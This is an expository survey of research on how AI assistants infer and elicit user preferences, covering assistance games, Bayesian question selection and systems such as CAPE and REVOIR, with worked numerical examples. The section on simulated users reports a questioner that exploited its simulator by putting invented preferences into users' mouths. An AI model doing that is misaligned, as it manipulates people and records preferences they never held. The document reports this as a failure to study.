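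P(g | a, s) ∝ P(g) · π(a | s, g)

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that a user with goal g would take action a in situation s, so it is a response model for behaviour. Suppose a player in a game is equally likely to want wood or food, and at each step would go north with probability 0.9 if she wanted wood and 0.3 if she wanted food. The probability that she wants wood is 0.75 after one step north and 0.9 after two.

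Finding the best plan is intractable even when every action has a predictable result. But in the cases that Fern and colleagues used to prove this, the user's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. People usually head towards what they want, so the assistant can learn their goal by watching them and rarely needs to give anything up to do so.

The assistant can therefore use a myopic rule. It works out how useful an action would be under each possible goal, then averages the results, weighted by how likely it thinks each goal is. This rule gives no value to information, so an assistant using it alone would never ask a question. Fern and colleagues thought a little look-ahead would be enough for the assistant to ask questions, but they did not test this.

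They proved a limit on how many offers of help a user will decline when she can ignore them without penalty, as when an assistant opens a door for her. The proof assumes that she always accepts help that suits her goal and never takes a step that is wrong for it. If the assistant offers whatever suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their prior probabilities, each offer she declines rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. With 16 equally likely goals, she declines at most four offers, however long the task is.

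Twelve graduate students tested the method in two games. In one, the player crosses a grid with doors between the squares, and the assistant opens a door before each move. The better version of the assistant saved 55% of the actions that an ideal player would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the other, a kitchen game with eight recipes, the better version saved 64%. In simulations of the door game, having the assistant look further ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62% but took 2.6 seconds per action instead of 0.03. In the kitchen game, it made almost no difference.

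### When the person knows that the machine is learning

Fern and colleagues assumed that the user acts as if the assistant were not there. But someone who knows that a machine is learning from her may act differently to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modelled this as a two-player game, now called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. Both know the prior for θ, but only the person knows its true value.

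In their example, the person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and the prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. If she ignores the robot, she should make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples and assumes she is ignoring it will conclude that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It will then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on what she makes and gains 4.1 on what the robot makes.

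In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Averaged over all values of θ, this raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because teaching matters most to people who are close to indifferent, and most people's preferences are strong enough for the robot to read correctly without it.

### From a game to a POMDP

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a POMDP can represent the whole game. They imagined a coordinator who does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and gives the person a rule with an action for every possible θ. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of values of θ, so three actions and ten values give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative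 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Their method also allows for people who are not perfectly rational.

The coordinator still requires the person and the robot to agree on a plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible in practice. The usual alternative is to fix a model of the person, π_H(a | s, θ), which gives the probability that she does a in state s if her parameter is θ. If the machine does b, the next state is s′ with probability

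P(s′ | s, b, θ) = Σ_a π_H(a | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where T gives the combined effect of both actions. The person is now part of the environment. Her parameter θ is the hidden part of the state, her actions are observations, and only the machine has choices left to make. Fern and colleagues' model is the special case in which θ is a goal. Boutilier's 2002 formulation is the case in which the person can only answer questions and the machine's first decision ends the game.

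A fixed model cannot show how the person would adapt to the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done with a different goal. In its example, a person is building one of two shapes out of blocks and can place the next block to the side or on top. Suppose the shapes are equally likely, and she always builds to the side for the first shape but does either with equal probability for the second. A block to the side then gives the first shape a probability of 2/3. If she instead always builds upwards for the second shape to make her goal clear, a block to the side makes the first shape certain. An assistant that is designed to treat her actions as deliberate signals when they aren't will be certain of the first shape after every block to the side, and wrong in a third of those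 cases.

### Asking, acting and waiting

In pure elicitation, the only alternative to asking a question is to stop. An assistant that keeps working can also act and let the person correct it. Suppose it is 70% sure how high a user wants a wall. The right wall is worth 1, asking a question subtracts 0.10, and correcting a mistake subtracts 0.20. Asking first is worth 0.90 and building immediately is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so the assistant should build. If a correction subtracted 0.50, building would be worth only 0.85 and the assistant should ask. The two options are equal when a correction subtracts one third. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a language-model assistant that makes this kind of comparison before deciding whether to ask.

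The best questions also depend on what the machine can do next. In the paperclip example, the robot needs to know whether θ is below 4/9, above 5/9 or in between, because a mixed batch ties with a single product at those two values. If the robot could no longer make a mixed batch, it would only need to know whether θ was above 0.5.

Sometimes the machine should keep its options open instead of asking or committing itself. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistance game in which the machine will learn the true reward function after some time. Until then, the best policy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to serve many possible reward functions later. For example, a builder's assistant who will see the plans in an hour can clear the site now but should wait to cut the timber.

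### Building a house from unseen plans

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person follows a plan to build a house in the video game Minecraft, using ten types of block (counting empty space) on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10. The assistant can't see the plan, only what she does. Each correct change to a block earns one point and each wrong change loses one, so placing a block has a positive immediate payoff only if the assistant is more than 50% sure it is correct.

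The researchers first tried a standard trial-and-error learning method. Early in training, the assistant placed most blocks incorrectly, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best of many variants built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero instead separates predicting the plan from acting on it. A neural network estimates the probability of each block type at every position and predicts the person's next action. Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves. The search helped mainly during training, and the finished assistant did just as well without it.

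After a practice round, sixteen people then each built the same house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. The order of the conditions varied. The table combines their ratings with results from a simulated person.

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant | Helpfulness, rated by real people (1–5) |
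|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others itself.

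The imitating assistant had only nine recorded sessions of a human helper to learn from, which weakens the comparison with imitation. The experiment also avoided the hardest part of elicitation, because the experimenters assigned each participant a house and displayed the plan on the screen, giving everyone a definite, fixed goal. The game also had no questions. The results show that a machine can infer a very complicated goal from behaviour, but not that it can help someone who is still deciding what to build.

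### When the model of the person is wrong

The assistant's inferences also depend on its model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two that only maximised reward completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Assistants trained with these two models did worst when paired with the other six. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combines planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions. It completed 26% in three minutes.

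Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrational people can be easier to learn from than rational ones, provided that the machine models them correctly. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and calculated how much each one's behaviour revealed about the rewards they sought. In small random environments, and given enough data, every bias was at some strength more informative than perfect rationality, except one based on Kahneman and Tversky's account of gains and losses.

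Rational people with different preferences may behave identically. In one simulation, a driver had one of four possible preferences, so identifying hers would take two bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever her preference, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, so her behaviour revealed about one bit.

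Random mistakes can also be informative. A shopper who never errs always picks the laptop she prefers, so her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it. Under the logistic response model with γ = 5, a shopper who picks the better of two laptops 84% of the time must value it about 0.33 more than the other. The machine can infer this difference only if it already knows γ.

With the wrong model, the advantage can become a serious handicap. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as rational apart from random noise, the inferred rewards were sometimes worse than the prior, so ignoring the behaviour would have been better. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The machine then infers that the two rewards are worth nearly the same to her. In many cases, modelling the right type of bias worked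 better than assuming noisy rationality, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong. However, all the people in these tests were simulated, and most of the environments were tiny.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the model. In the worst case, if actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any model and any set of recorded actions there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. Her behaviour differs from the model only around the recorded actions. In one example, an action within a tiny interval around the recorded one becomes a billion times more likely, but only under certain rewards. The interval can be so narrow that her overall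 behaviour hardly changes, but the recorded action is now evidence for a completely different reward.

Real people are unlikely to deviate from a model at exactly the points that someone happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore proved a second result under two conditions. There must be a single reward that best fits the data under the true model of the person. The probabilities of actions must also vary smoothly with the reward, so that an action that becomes less likely as the reward parameter rises does not become likelier again as it rises further. Then

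expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour, averaged over the situations she meets, and c measures how sharply the data distinguish between rewards. With c = 2 and D = 0.01, the typical error is at most about 0.1. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving that limit requires reducing D to a quarter.

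This does not contradict Chan and colleagues. Treating a short-sighted person as a noisy planner is a large modelling error, so D is large and the bound guarantees little. Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the error in the inferred landing site fell steadily. But the experimenters could measure this error only because they had set the true landing site themselves.

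Nobody can calculate D for a real user, because it compares the model with her behaviour given her true reward, which the machine is still trying to learn. A model can also predict her behaviour well and be wrong about her reward. If she always takes the small reward nearby, she may be short-sighted or she may like it better. Both explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but an assistant should fetch her the larger reward only if the first is right. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption.

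An assistant can instead keep both explanations open. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats a person's biases as part of the hidden state, alongside her reward function, and plans advice while uncertain about both. Her choices in different situations can then distinguish the explanations. If both rewards are equally close, a short-sighted person will take the larger one, but someone who prefers the smaller one will still choose it.

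Another explanation is that she doesn't yet know what she likes. Assistance games exclude this possibility because they assume she knows θ from the start. The woman who expected to like apples better than bananas still had good reason to buy a banana for the first of three lunches, to test that expectation. An assistant that assumed she knew her tastes would mistake the experiment for a preference and order more bananas. These models also keep θ fixed, so they cannot represent an assistant that influences what she wants. Later researchers have studied that influence separately.

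## Questions in ordinary language, 2023 to 2026

For the systems in the earlier sections, designers had to list the outcomes, goals and permitted answers in advance. This limited what the systems could ask, and a patient could not reply "it depends how long I would be in hospital". Language models removed much of this restriction. They can word a new question to suit the conversation, interpret a free-text answer, and write hypotheses about the user as ordinary sentences. They can also supply a prior, because their training text describes what many people want from holidays, films and breakfasts.

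Early systems left the whole interview to a language model. GATE, which Belinda Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, prompts the model to ask open-ended questions about how the user wants a task done. It has no explicit belief about the user's preferences, so it cannot calculate the value of an answer. In 2024 Kunal Handa and colleagues introduced OPEN, which divides the work between a language model and a Bayesian program. The language model proposes the relevant features and words the questions, while the Bayesian program tracks the user's likely preferences and selects pairs of options to ask about. Several systems from 2026 divide the work similarly but differ in where the prior comes from and what makes a question worth asking.

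### Predicting preferences without asking about them

Someone who asks a chatbot how to treat lower back pain may be a physical therapist who wants anatomy and evidence, or a patient who wants simple advice. The request is clear in both cases, but a reply that suits one will frustrate the other. Bose and colleagues designed CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation) for a chatbot that knows nothing about the user.

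The interview is modelled as a POMDP. The hidden state is a profile of how the user feels about each of 15 criteria, such as humour, formal definitions and real-world examples. Each question covers one criterion. After five questions, CAPE predicts the whole profile and passes it to a language model, which writes the reply. Users typically care about only two to four of the criteria, so five questions can easily miss some of them.

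CAPE fills the gaps by assuming that a hidden variable z, which describes what sort of user she is, explains why certain preferences go together. For a task x and a given z, it treats her preferences as independent:

P(m | z, x) = Π_c P(v_c | c, z, x)

Here m is the whole profile and v_c is her preference on criterion c. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates the belief about z:

P(z | all answers, x) ∝ P(latest answer | z, x) · P(z | earlier answers, x)

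Suppose half of all users are casual readers and half are formal ones, and that 80% of casual readers but only 20% of formal ones want a conversational tone. A user who says she doesn't want a conversational tone has a 0.8 probability of being a formal reader. If 75% of formal readers and 5% of casual ones want formal definitions, the probability that she wants them rises from 0.40 to 0.61 without a question from CAPE about them. Chajewska and Koller used patient types in the same way in 2000.

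The best-performing version replaces the types with linear regression. It learns from earlier users' complete profiles to predict a user's preference on each criterion from the preferences already known. It needs about 12,000 numbers for all four data sets, while the language models in the comparison have eight billion parameters.

CAPE can choose questions by their information gain about z. In the example, the question about tone yields 0.28 bits. If half the readers of each type want a slow pace, a question about pace yields 0 bits, because the answer does not help to tell the types apart. But a user who wants a slow pace may care about it more than anything else. The regression version has the same weakness, because it scores a question only by what the answer reveals about the other criteria. This may be one reason why rules that favoured the most uncertain criterion did at least as well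 on three of the four data sets, though all the differences were tiny.

### What five questions added

Bose and colleagues used 100 problems in each of four fields, with 50 simulated users per problem, and tested CAPE on problems it had not seen in training. They scored each reply on a scale where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is a reply written with full knowledge of the user's profile.

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
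|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 | 68.5 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 | 80.8 |

CAPE averaged 80.8, against 68.5 for a language model that had learned to ask questions by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error guided by a score. Giving every user the average profile, without asking anything, scored 75.5, and CAPE's five questions closed only about a fifth of the remaining gap. Most of CAPE's lead over the trained model therefore came from knowing the population. The choice of questions mattered little, since random ones did almost as well. However, an average score can understate how much questions help unusual users, whom the average profile fits worst.

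CAPE responded more to what users told it than the trained model did. Bose and colleagues compared users whose conversations were identical until they gave different answers to the same question. CAPE then asked them different follow-up questions in 39 to 62% of cases, depending on the data set, compared with 0 to 28% for the trained model. On the mathematics problems, the trained model asked everybody the same questions. In one medical example, a violin maker wanted symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and an explanation he could follow at his own pace. The trained model asked about five other things, and he had no strong preference on four of them.

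Varying the questions is not enough to produce good replies. CollabLLM, a model other researchers trained to be a better conversational partner, changed its follow-ups more often than CAPE on the mathematics problems (44% against 39%), but its replies scored only 26.

### Why final scores teach so little

Bose and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning faces a much harder problem than CAPE does. A model that learns by trial and error conducts a whole interview and receives one score at the end, with no indication of which of the five questions helped. With 15 criteria, there are 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 = 360,360 possible sequences of five questions. If each question has five possible answers, there are 360,360 × 5⁵, or about 1.1 billion, possible conversations, and each extra question multiplies that number.

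CAPE learns from complete profiles, in which every criterion comes with its own answer. For the version with types, the number of profiles it needs grows roughly in proportion to

K · C · V / ε²

where K is the number of types, C the number of criteria, V the number of possible answers and ε the permitted error. The number of questions in the interview does not appear, so a system that asked ten questions would need no more profiles than one that asked five.

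The argument explains why reinforcement learning does poorly here, but does not prove that it must. A neural network can apply what it learned in one conversation to similar ones, so it does not have to try them all. The experiment also put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage. Bose and colleagues removed preferences that recur across many tasks, which made a fixed list of generally useful questions less effective, and they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A drawback of CAPE is that somebody has to collect the complete profiles, which means putting early users through the kind of long interview that later users avoid.

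### Asking only when it beats acting

CAPE always asks five questions, but REVOIR, the assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues presented in September 2026, decides each time whether to ask any. They tested it on ambiguous requests such as "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", where the user may mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake.

In this test, a language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores to sum to one and uses the result as its belief. These weighted hypotheses are *particles*, a small sample that stands in for all the possibilities. The model then writes five candidate questions. For each question and hypothesis, it simulates the user's answer, updates the belief and estimates how good the resulting reply would be. The value of asking is

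V_ask = E[value of acting after the answer] − cost of the question − cost of the answer

and REVOIR asks only if this exceeds V_act, the value of acting now.

Suppose the 1947 film scores 8 and the remake scores 2, giving them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the right actor is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, answering "Edmund Gwenn" is worth 0.8. Asking which film she means guarantees the right answer, so REVOIR should ask if the total penalty for asking is below 0.2. But it could also name the actors in both films. If she values that longer reply at 0.95, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.05. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the models in the experiments, similarly listed the actors from four productions. Its direct answers scored higher than those of any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length.

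The scores from 0 to 10 are a weak point. Bayes' rule requires the probability that a user with a given intention would say these words. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked the model to rate consistency instead of using its word probabilities, which are distorted by typos and text length. If the model had scored the two films 9 and 4, the probability of the remake would be 0.31 and asking the question would be worth up to 0.31. The method provides no way to determine which pair of scores is right.

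REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong reply, so V_act includes the value of trying again after a correction. The table shows how a small model behaved when its reply ended the conversation and when users could correct it. It also includes a variant that used the same beliefs but valued questions by information gain.

| | Questions if the reply is final | Questions if users can correct it | Corrections |
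|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Information-gain variant | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.7 |

Accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.56 in all four cases. REVOIR asked half as many questions when users could correct it, while the other version asked almost as many as before. These figures come from runs with a generous limit on message length. With the tightest limit, REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct it, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

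In the second test, a simulated kitchen, the assistant prepared meals such as an omelette for users with hidden preferences, for example for non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. This test did not include corrections. The ranges in the table cover both the simulated users available during development and new ones.

| | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
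| Fine-tuned to ask | 43–44% | 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56–59% | 2 |
| Told the preferences in advance | 66% | 0 |

With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. An assistant that knew every preference still satisfied only 66% of them, so the cooking, rather than the questions, caused much of the remaining failure.

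REVOIR's performance depends on how it represents preferences as well as on its rule for deciding when to ask. The best version keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version keeps six particles, each a complete list of preferences. Ten yes-or-no preferences allow 1,024 combinations, so six lists will usually miss the right one. Without examples, this version satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, no better than an ordinary prompted model, although it used the same rule.

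### Informative questions with no value

The information-gain variant asked too many questions because it chose them to reduce uncertainty about the user, whether or not the answers would improve the reply. It could also ask the wrong question. Suppose an assistant is making an omelette for a user who is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee and has a 10% chance of avoiding dairy. Asking about the drink yields more information than asking about dairy (1 bit versus 0.47). But she has not ordered a drink, so knowing which she prefers cannot improve her breakfast. If an omelette with milk is worth 1 to a user who eats dairy and 0 to one who avoids it, asking about dairy raises the omelette's expected value from 0.9 to 1.

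The value of the dairy question depends on what else is in the fridge. If the assistant has oat milk, and an omelette made with it is worth 0.97 to people who eat dairy and 1 to those who don't, it can use oat milk without asking and get an expected value of 0.973. The question is then worth only 0.027, although it still yields 0.47 bits of information.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that choosing questions by information gain is a special case of their method, REVOIR. REVOIR chooses the questions with the highest information gain when there is no penalty for asking questions and the reward for a good omelette is replaced by a reward for certainty about the user (the logarithm of the probability of the true hypothesis). A designer who uses information gain is therefore treating knowledge of the user as the goal.

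### Combining remarks, rules and comparisons

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of information gain that is more closely tied to the decision. Its system recommends investment portfolios and scores a question by how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about how the user would rank them. Questions unrelated to the ranking therefore score nothing, but a question that only reveals which of two poor portfolios is worse still scores well.

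GUIDE can ask the user to choose between two portfolios, to say which of two goals matters more, or to confirm a rule such as a limit on risk. Every answer updates the same belief over 200 possible weightings of goals such as low fees and steady income. For choices between portfolios, GUIDE uses the logistic response model. For free text, a language model scores what a remark implies about each goal. "I love volatility", for example, raises the probability of weightings in which the user tolerates risk. Like REVOIR's consistency scores, these scores are a substitute for the probability that a user with a given weighting would make the remark.

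The prior comes from a survey of American investors. A program searches the survey for patterns, such as cryptocurrency owners tolerating more risk, and a developer can read, edit or reject each one before the system uses it. These patterns are easier to check than a prior hidden inside a language model. But because they describe groups, the system starts with a wrong belief about a risk-tolerant user from a cautious age group, and she has to use some of her answers to correct it.

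Tiwari and colleagues simulated five types of investor, with 50 conversations each and a catalogue of 75 portfolios. GUIDE's average regret was 0.278 after one question, compared with 0.678 for OPEN, and GUIDE's fell to 0.038 after five. A version that could only compare portfolios, but kept the prior and the search for relevant goals, started at 0.279, so the variety of questions did not cause the early lead. The variety helped over the next few turns and then became a drawback. For two of the investors, regret fluctuated after reaching its minimum, and the comparison-only version ended with lower regret. The simulated investors had linear utility functions, the form GUIDE assumes.

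### Questions that pay off later

An assistant making an omelette today doesn't need to know whether the user prefers tea or coffee, but the question may be worth asking if the assistant will make breakfast all year. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, study when to ask such questions if an assistant books travel, shops and arranges meetings for the same person over many tasks. Suppose that knowing a user's seat preference adds 0.05 to the utility of each flight booking and that asking about it subtracts 0.15. An assistant that considers only the current booking will never ask, because asking would lower utility by 0.10. Over four flights, the answer adds 0.20, so asking once produces a net gain of 0.05.

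Wang and colleagues estimate the value of an answer by adding up its expected benefits over future tasks, then subtract the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing something private. In their simulation of 20 tasks, 34.4% of the preferences worth learning were like the seat preference, valuable overall but never worth a question for a single task. A system that counted only the benefit to the current task learned 5.1% of these, while theirs learned 80.3%.

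Learning more of them is not always better. An ideal planner that knew the hidden answers and the future tasks would have asked about only 44.9%, so their system probably asked too many questions. Over ten tasks, each worth at most 1, it gained users 6.76 after costs, slightly more than the 6.66 from the system that looked only at the current task. Among users who had such preferences, the advantage over 20 tasks was 0.26. Letting a language model pick the facts it judged most worth knowing did worse than both systems and left users worse off than asking nothing.

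The calculation also assumes that the user's answer stays true. If the user's tastes change after two flights, the 0.15 lost by asking exceeds the 0.10 gained, and the assistant may keep booking the wrong seat.

### When no question is needed

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for whether a question is necessary. Suppose a group looking for a flat has not said whether a garden matters more than a short commute. The assistant should ask only if the answer would change which flat is best, and otherwise choose the best flat without asking. If no flat fits the budget, the answer won't help, and the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

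The rule for acting amounts to minimax regret with a limit of zero, since it accepts only an option that is best under every remaining possibility. It ignores the burden of asking, so it would require a question about the oat milk even though at most 0.03 is at stake. But it needs no prior, and a computer can check exactly whether a response is right.

Li and colleagues gave four language models 4,320 such tasks. GPT-6-Astra chose the right type of response in 93% of them. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should simply have acted, as did 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551. In the REVOIR experiments, by contrast, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave reasoning models more time to think, and the models asked very few questions, even though more would have improved their answers.

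The difference probably lies in the tasks. Li and colleagues' prompts named asking and changing the requirements as possible responses, which may encourage a model to choose them when it detects missing information. A model given an ordinary factual question can always produce some answer. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Li and colleagues built pairs of similar tasks in which only one task required a question or a change. GPT-6-Astra handled both tasks correctly in 77% of these pairs, and in 98% after the instructions spelled out what each response had to contain. A tendency to ask too much or too little may therefore depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

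### One step ahead, a plan, or training

REVOIR and CAPE both choose each question without planning later ones. Boutilier's seven-outcome problem showed how such a system can fail to ask the first of several useful questions, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. Their kitchen results may contain an example. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, yet REVOIR stopped after about two questions and performed well below an assistant with full knowledge. It may have stopped because no single further answer seemed likely to change the meal. Errors in its estimates could also have made it stop, and the experiment included no planner for comparison.

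Planning with a language model takes a lot of computation. With five candidate questions and five hypotheses, REVOIR simulates 25 answers to look one step ahead. Looking two steps ahead in the same way would take another 625. Updating CAPE's beliefs takes much less computation, and Bose and colleagues suggest using those beliefs to search several questions ahead or to train a questioner with a reward after each answer. Either would test planning more fairly than their comparison with reinforcement learning, in which the model had to learn about the population and plan the interview at the same time.

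Other researchers train the questioner on examples. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) take complete profiles of film viewers, remove one fact at a time from the most specific to the most general, and train a model to ask the question that would recover the next missing fact. The trained model asks about favourite genres first and works towards directors. The conversation is natural, but the method aims to rebuild the profile. Like information gain, it therefore rewards a question about directors even if the answer would not change which film the system recommends.

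De Lima and Yang (2026), in *YIELD*, give a reason to prefer training for open-ended interviews. The hidden state is everything the other person might know, think or believe, and they consider it infeasible to maintain a probability distribution over that, so they use the language model's internal representation of the conversation instead. They collected 2,281 transcripts of real interviews, including oral histories and court hearings, and trained models on 80% of them. The transcripts average 171 turns. However, the interviewers in them were gathering information for an institution, not trying to make a better decision for the person answering.

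In short interviews that end in a clear decision, systems that keep an explicit belief about the user's preferences and choose questions with a one-step rule have so far done better than systems trained to ask questions. The trained systems used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a stronger model might learn to ask good questions without an explicit belief.

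### Simulated users

Almost all these results come from simulated users. In CAPE's experiments, one language model played the user, and another, GPT-4.1, both wrote the replies and scored them. Simulation lets researchers test thousands of conversations against a known profile, but it also means a method can succeed by exploiting the simulator's habits.

Bose and colleagues found one method doing so in a separate experiment, where they trained a questioner with a cooperative simulated user who elaborated on each answer. The questioner learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned" and attribute preferences to the user that he had never expressed, such as a liking for auditory repetition. The simulated user went along with these claims, so training did not correct the problem. A real user might object, but if people partly construct their preferences while answering, some might accept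 the suggestion, and the system would record a preference that it had introduced itself.

CAPE's test problems come from PrefDisco, a benchmark that Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues published in 2026. Everyone who worked on PrefDisco also worked on CAPE. According to Bose and colleagues, PrefDisco showed that leading models asked poor questions even when told to ask, and that 29% of their attempts produced replies that fitted the user worse than a generic reply. That failure rate is high, but it does not show that asking made replies worse on average. Even a perfect questioner would sometimes update towards the wrong type for an unusual user and give a worse reply. In CAPE's experiments, a small model told to ask still averaged 25 on a scale where a generic reply scored 0.

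Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine members of a university read logged conversations, imagine that they had asked the original question, and judge whether the final reply would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. They agreed in 64 of the 71 conversations where the simulated user had accepted the reply, but in only 8 of the 18 where it had rejected the reply. In six of the conversations where they accepted a reply that the simulated user had rejected, the reply looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

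This matters for corrections, because people can correct only the mistakes they notice. In the film example, assume that a question or a correction reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05. If the user notices every mistake, answering "Edmund Gwenn" immediately is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99 and asking first is worth 0.95, so REVOIR should answer. But someone thinking of the remake may not realise that this name belongs to the other film. If half of such users miss the mistake, answering is worth only 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.895, and REVOIR should ask. Acting first therefore looks safer than it is when the simulated user knows exactly what she meant and checks every reply against it.

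In another test, simulated users gave an inattentive reply such as "Just go with your best guess" one time in five, and REVOIR still did well. Such replies are easy to handle because they carry no information. The test did not include confident wrong answers, which would do more damage.

CAPE also instructed its simulated users to be consistent and not to make up preferences missing from their profiles. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students could not have followed the instruction to be consistent, because they chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. If people construct their preferences when asked about them, many could not avoid making them up.

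## Tests of stability and accuracy, 2020 to 2026

Most of the simulated users in recent experiments have fixed preferences and report them honestly, apart from random noise. Real people may also make random errors, but they may consistently overstate or understate what they value as well. Their preferences may change before the outcome arrives, or the questions and the system may change them. In the 2020s, researchers tested how often people change their answers, and AI researchers began to model systems that alter what their users want.

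### Four departures in the two-treatment example

In the example, treatment A is worth u, treatment B is worth 0.6, and asking whether u is at least 0.6 adds 0.08 to the expected result.

Random errors reduce this value in proportion to their frequency. If the patient answers wrongly with probability e, the question is worth 0.08 − 0.26e, or 0.054 when e is 10%. If errors at that rate are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, and following it is worth 0.073 before any deduction for the extra questions.

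Suppose instead that the patient always overstates u by b and the system does not know it. She says yes whenever u is at least 0.6 − b, so patients with u between 0.6 − b and 0.6 receive A although B would be better for them. They make up a share b of the prior and lose b/2 each on average, so the overall loss is b²/2 and the question is worth 0.08 − b²/2. The question is worth nothing at b = 0.4 and does harm when b is larger. Repeating it makes the system more confident without making it more accurate, because the patient gives the same answer every time.

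Small biases reduce the question's value only slightly on average, because the loss depends on the square of b. A bias of 0.10 to 0.15, as large as the gap between Lenert and colleagues' two search procedures, would reduce the value by 0.005 to 0.011. A bias of 0.28, the largest gap they found between combinations of method and procedure, would reduce it by about half. A system that knew b could avoid the loss by asking about 0.6 + b. Understating u is also less harmful here than overstating it, because at worst every patient says no and the system prescribes B, as it would have done without asking.

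Now suppose that the patient answers accurately, but that with probability p her utility changes to a fresh draw from the prior before the outcome arrives. If the system knows p, it expects a patient who says yes to have a later utility of

(1 − p) × 0.8 + p × 0.5 = 0.8 − 0.3p

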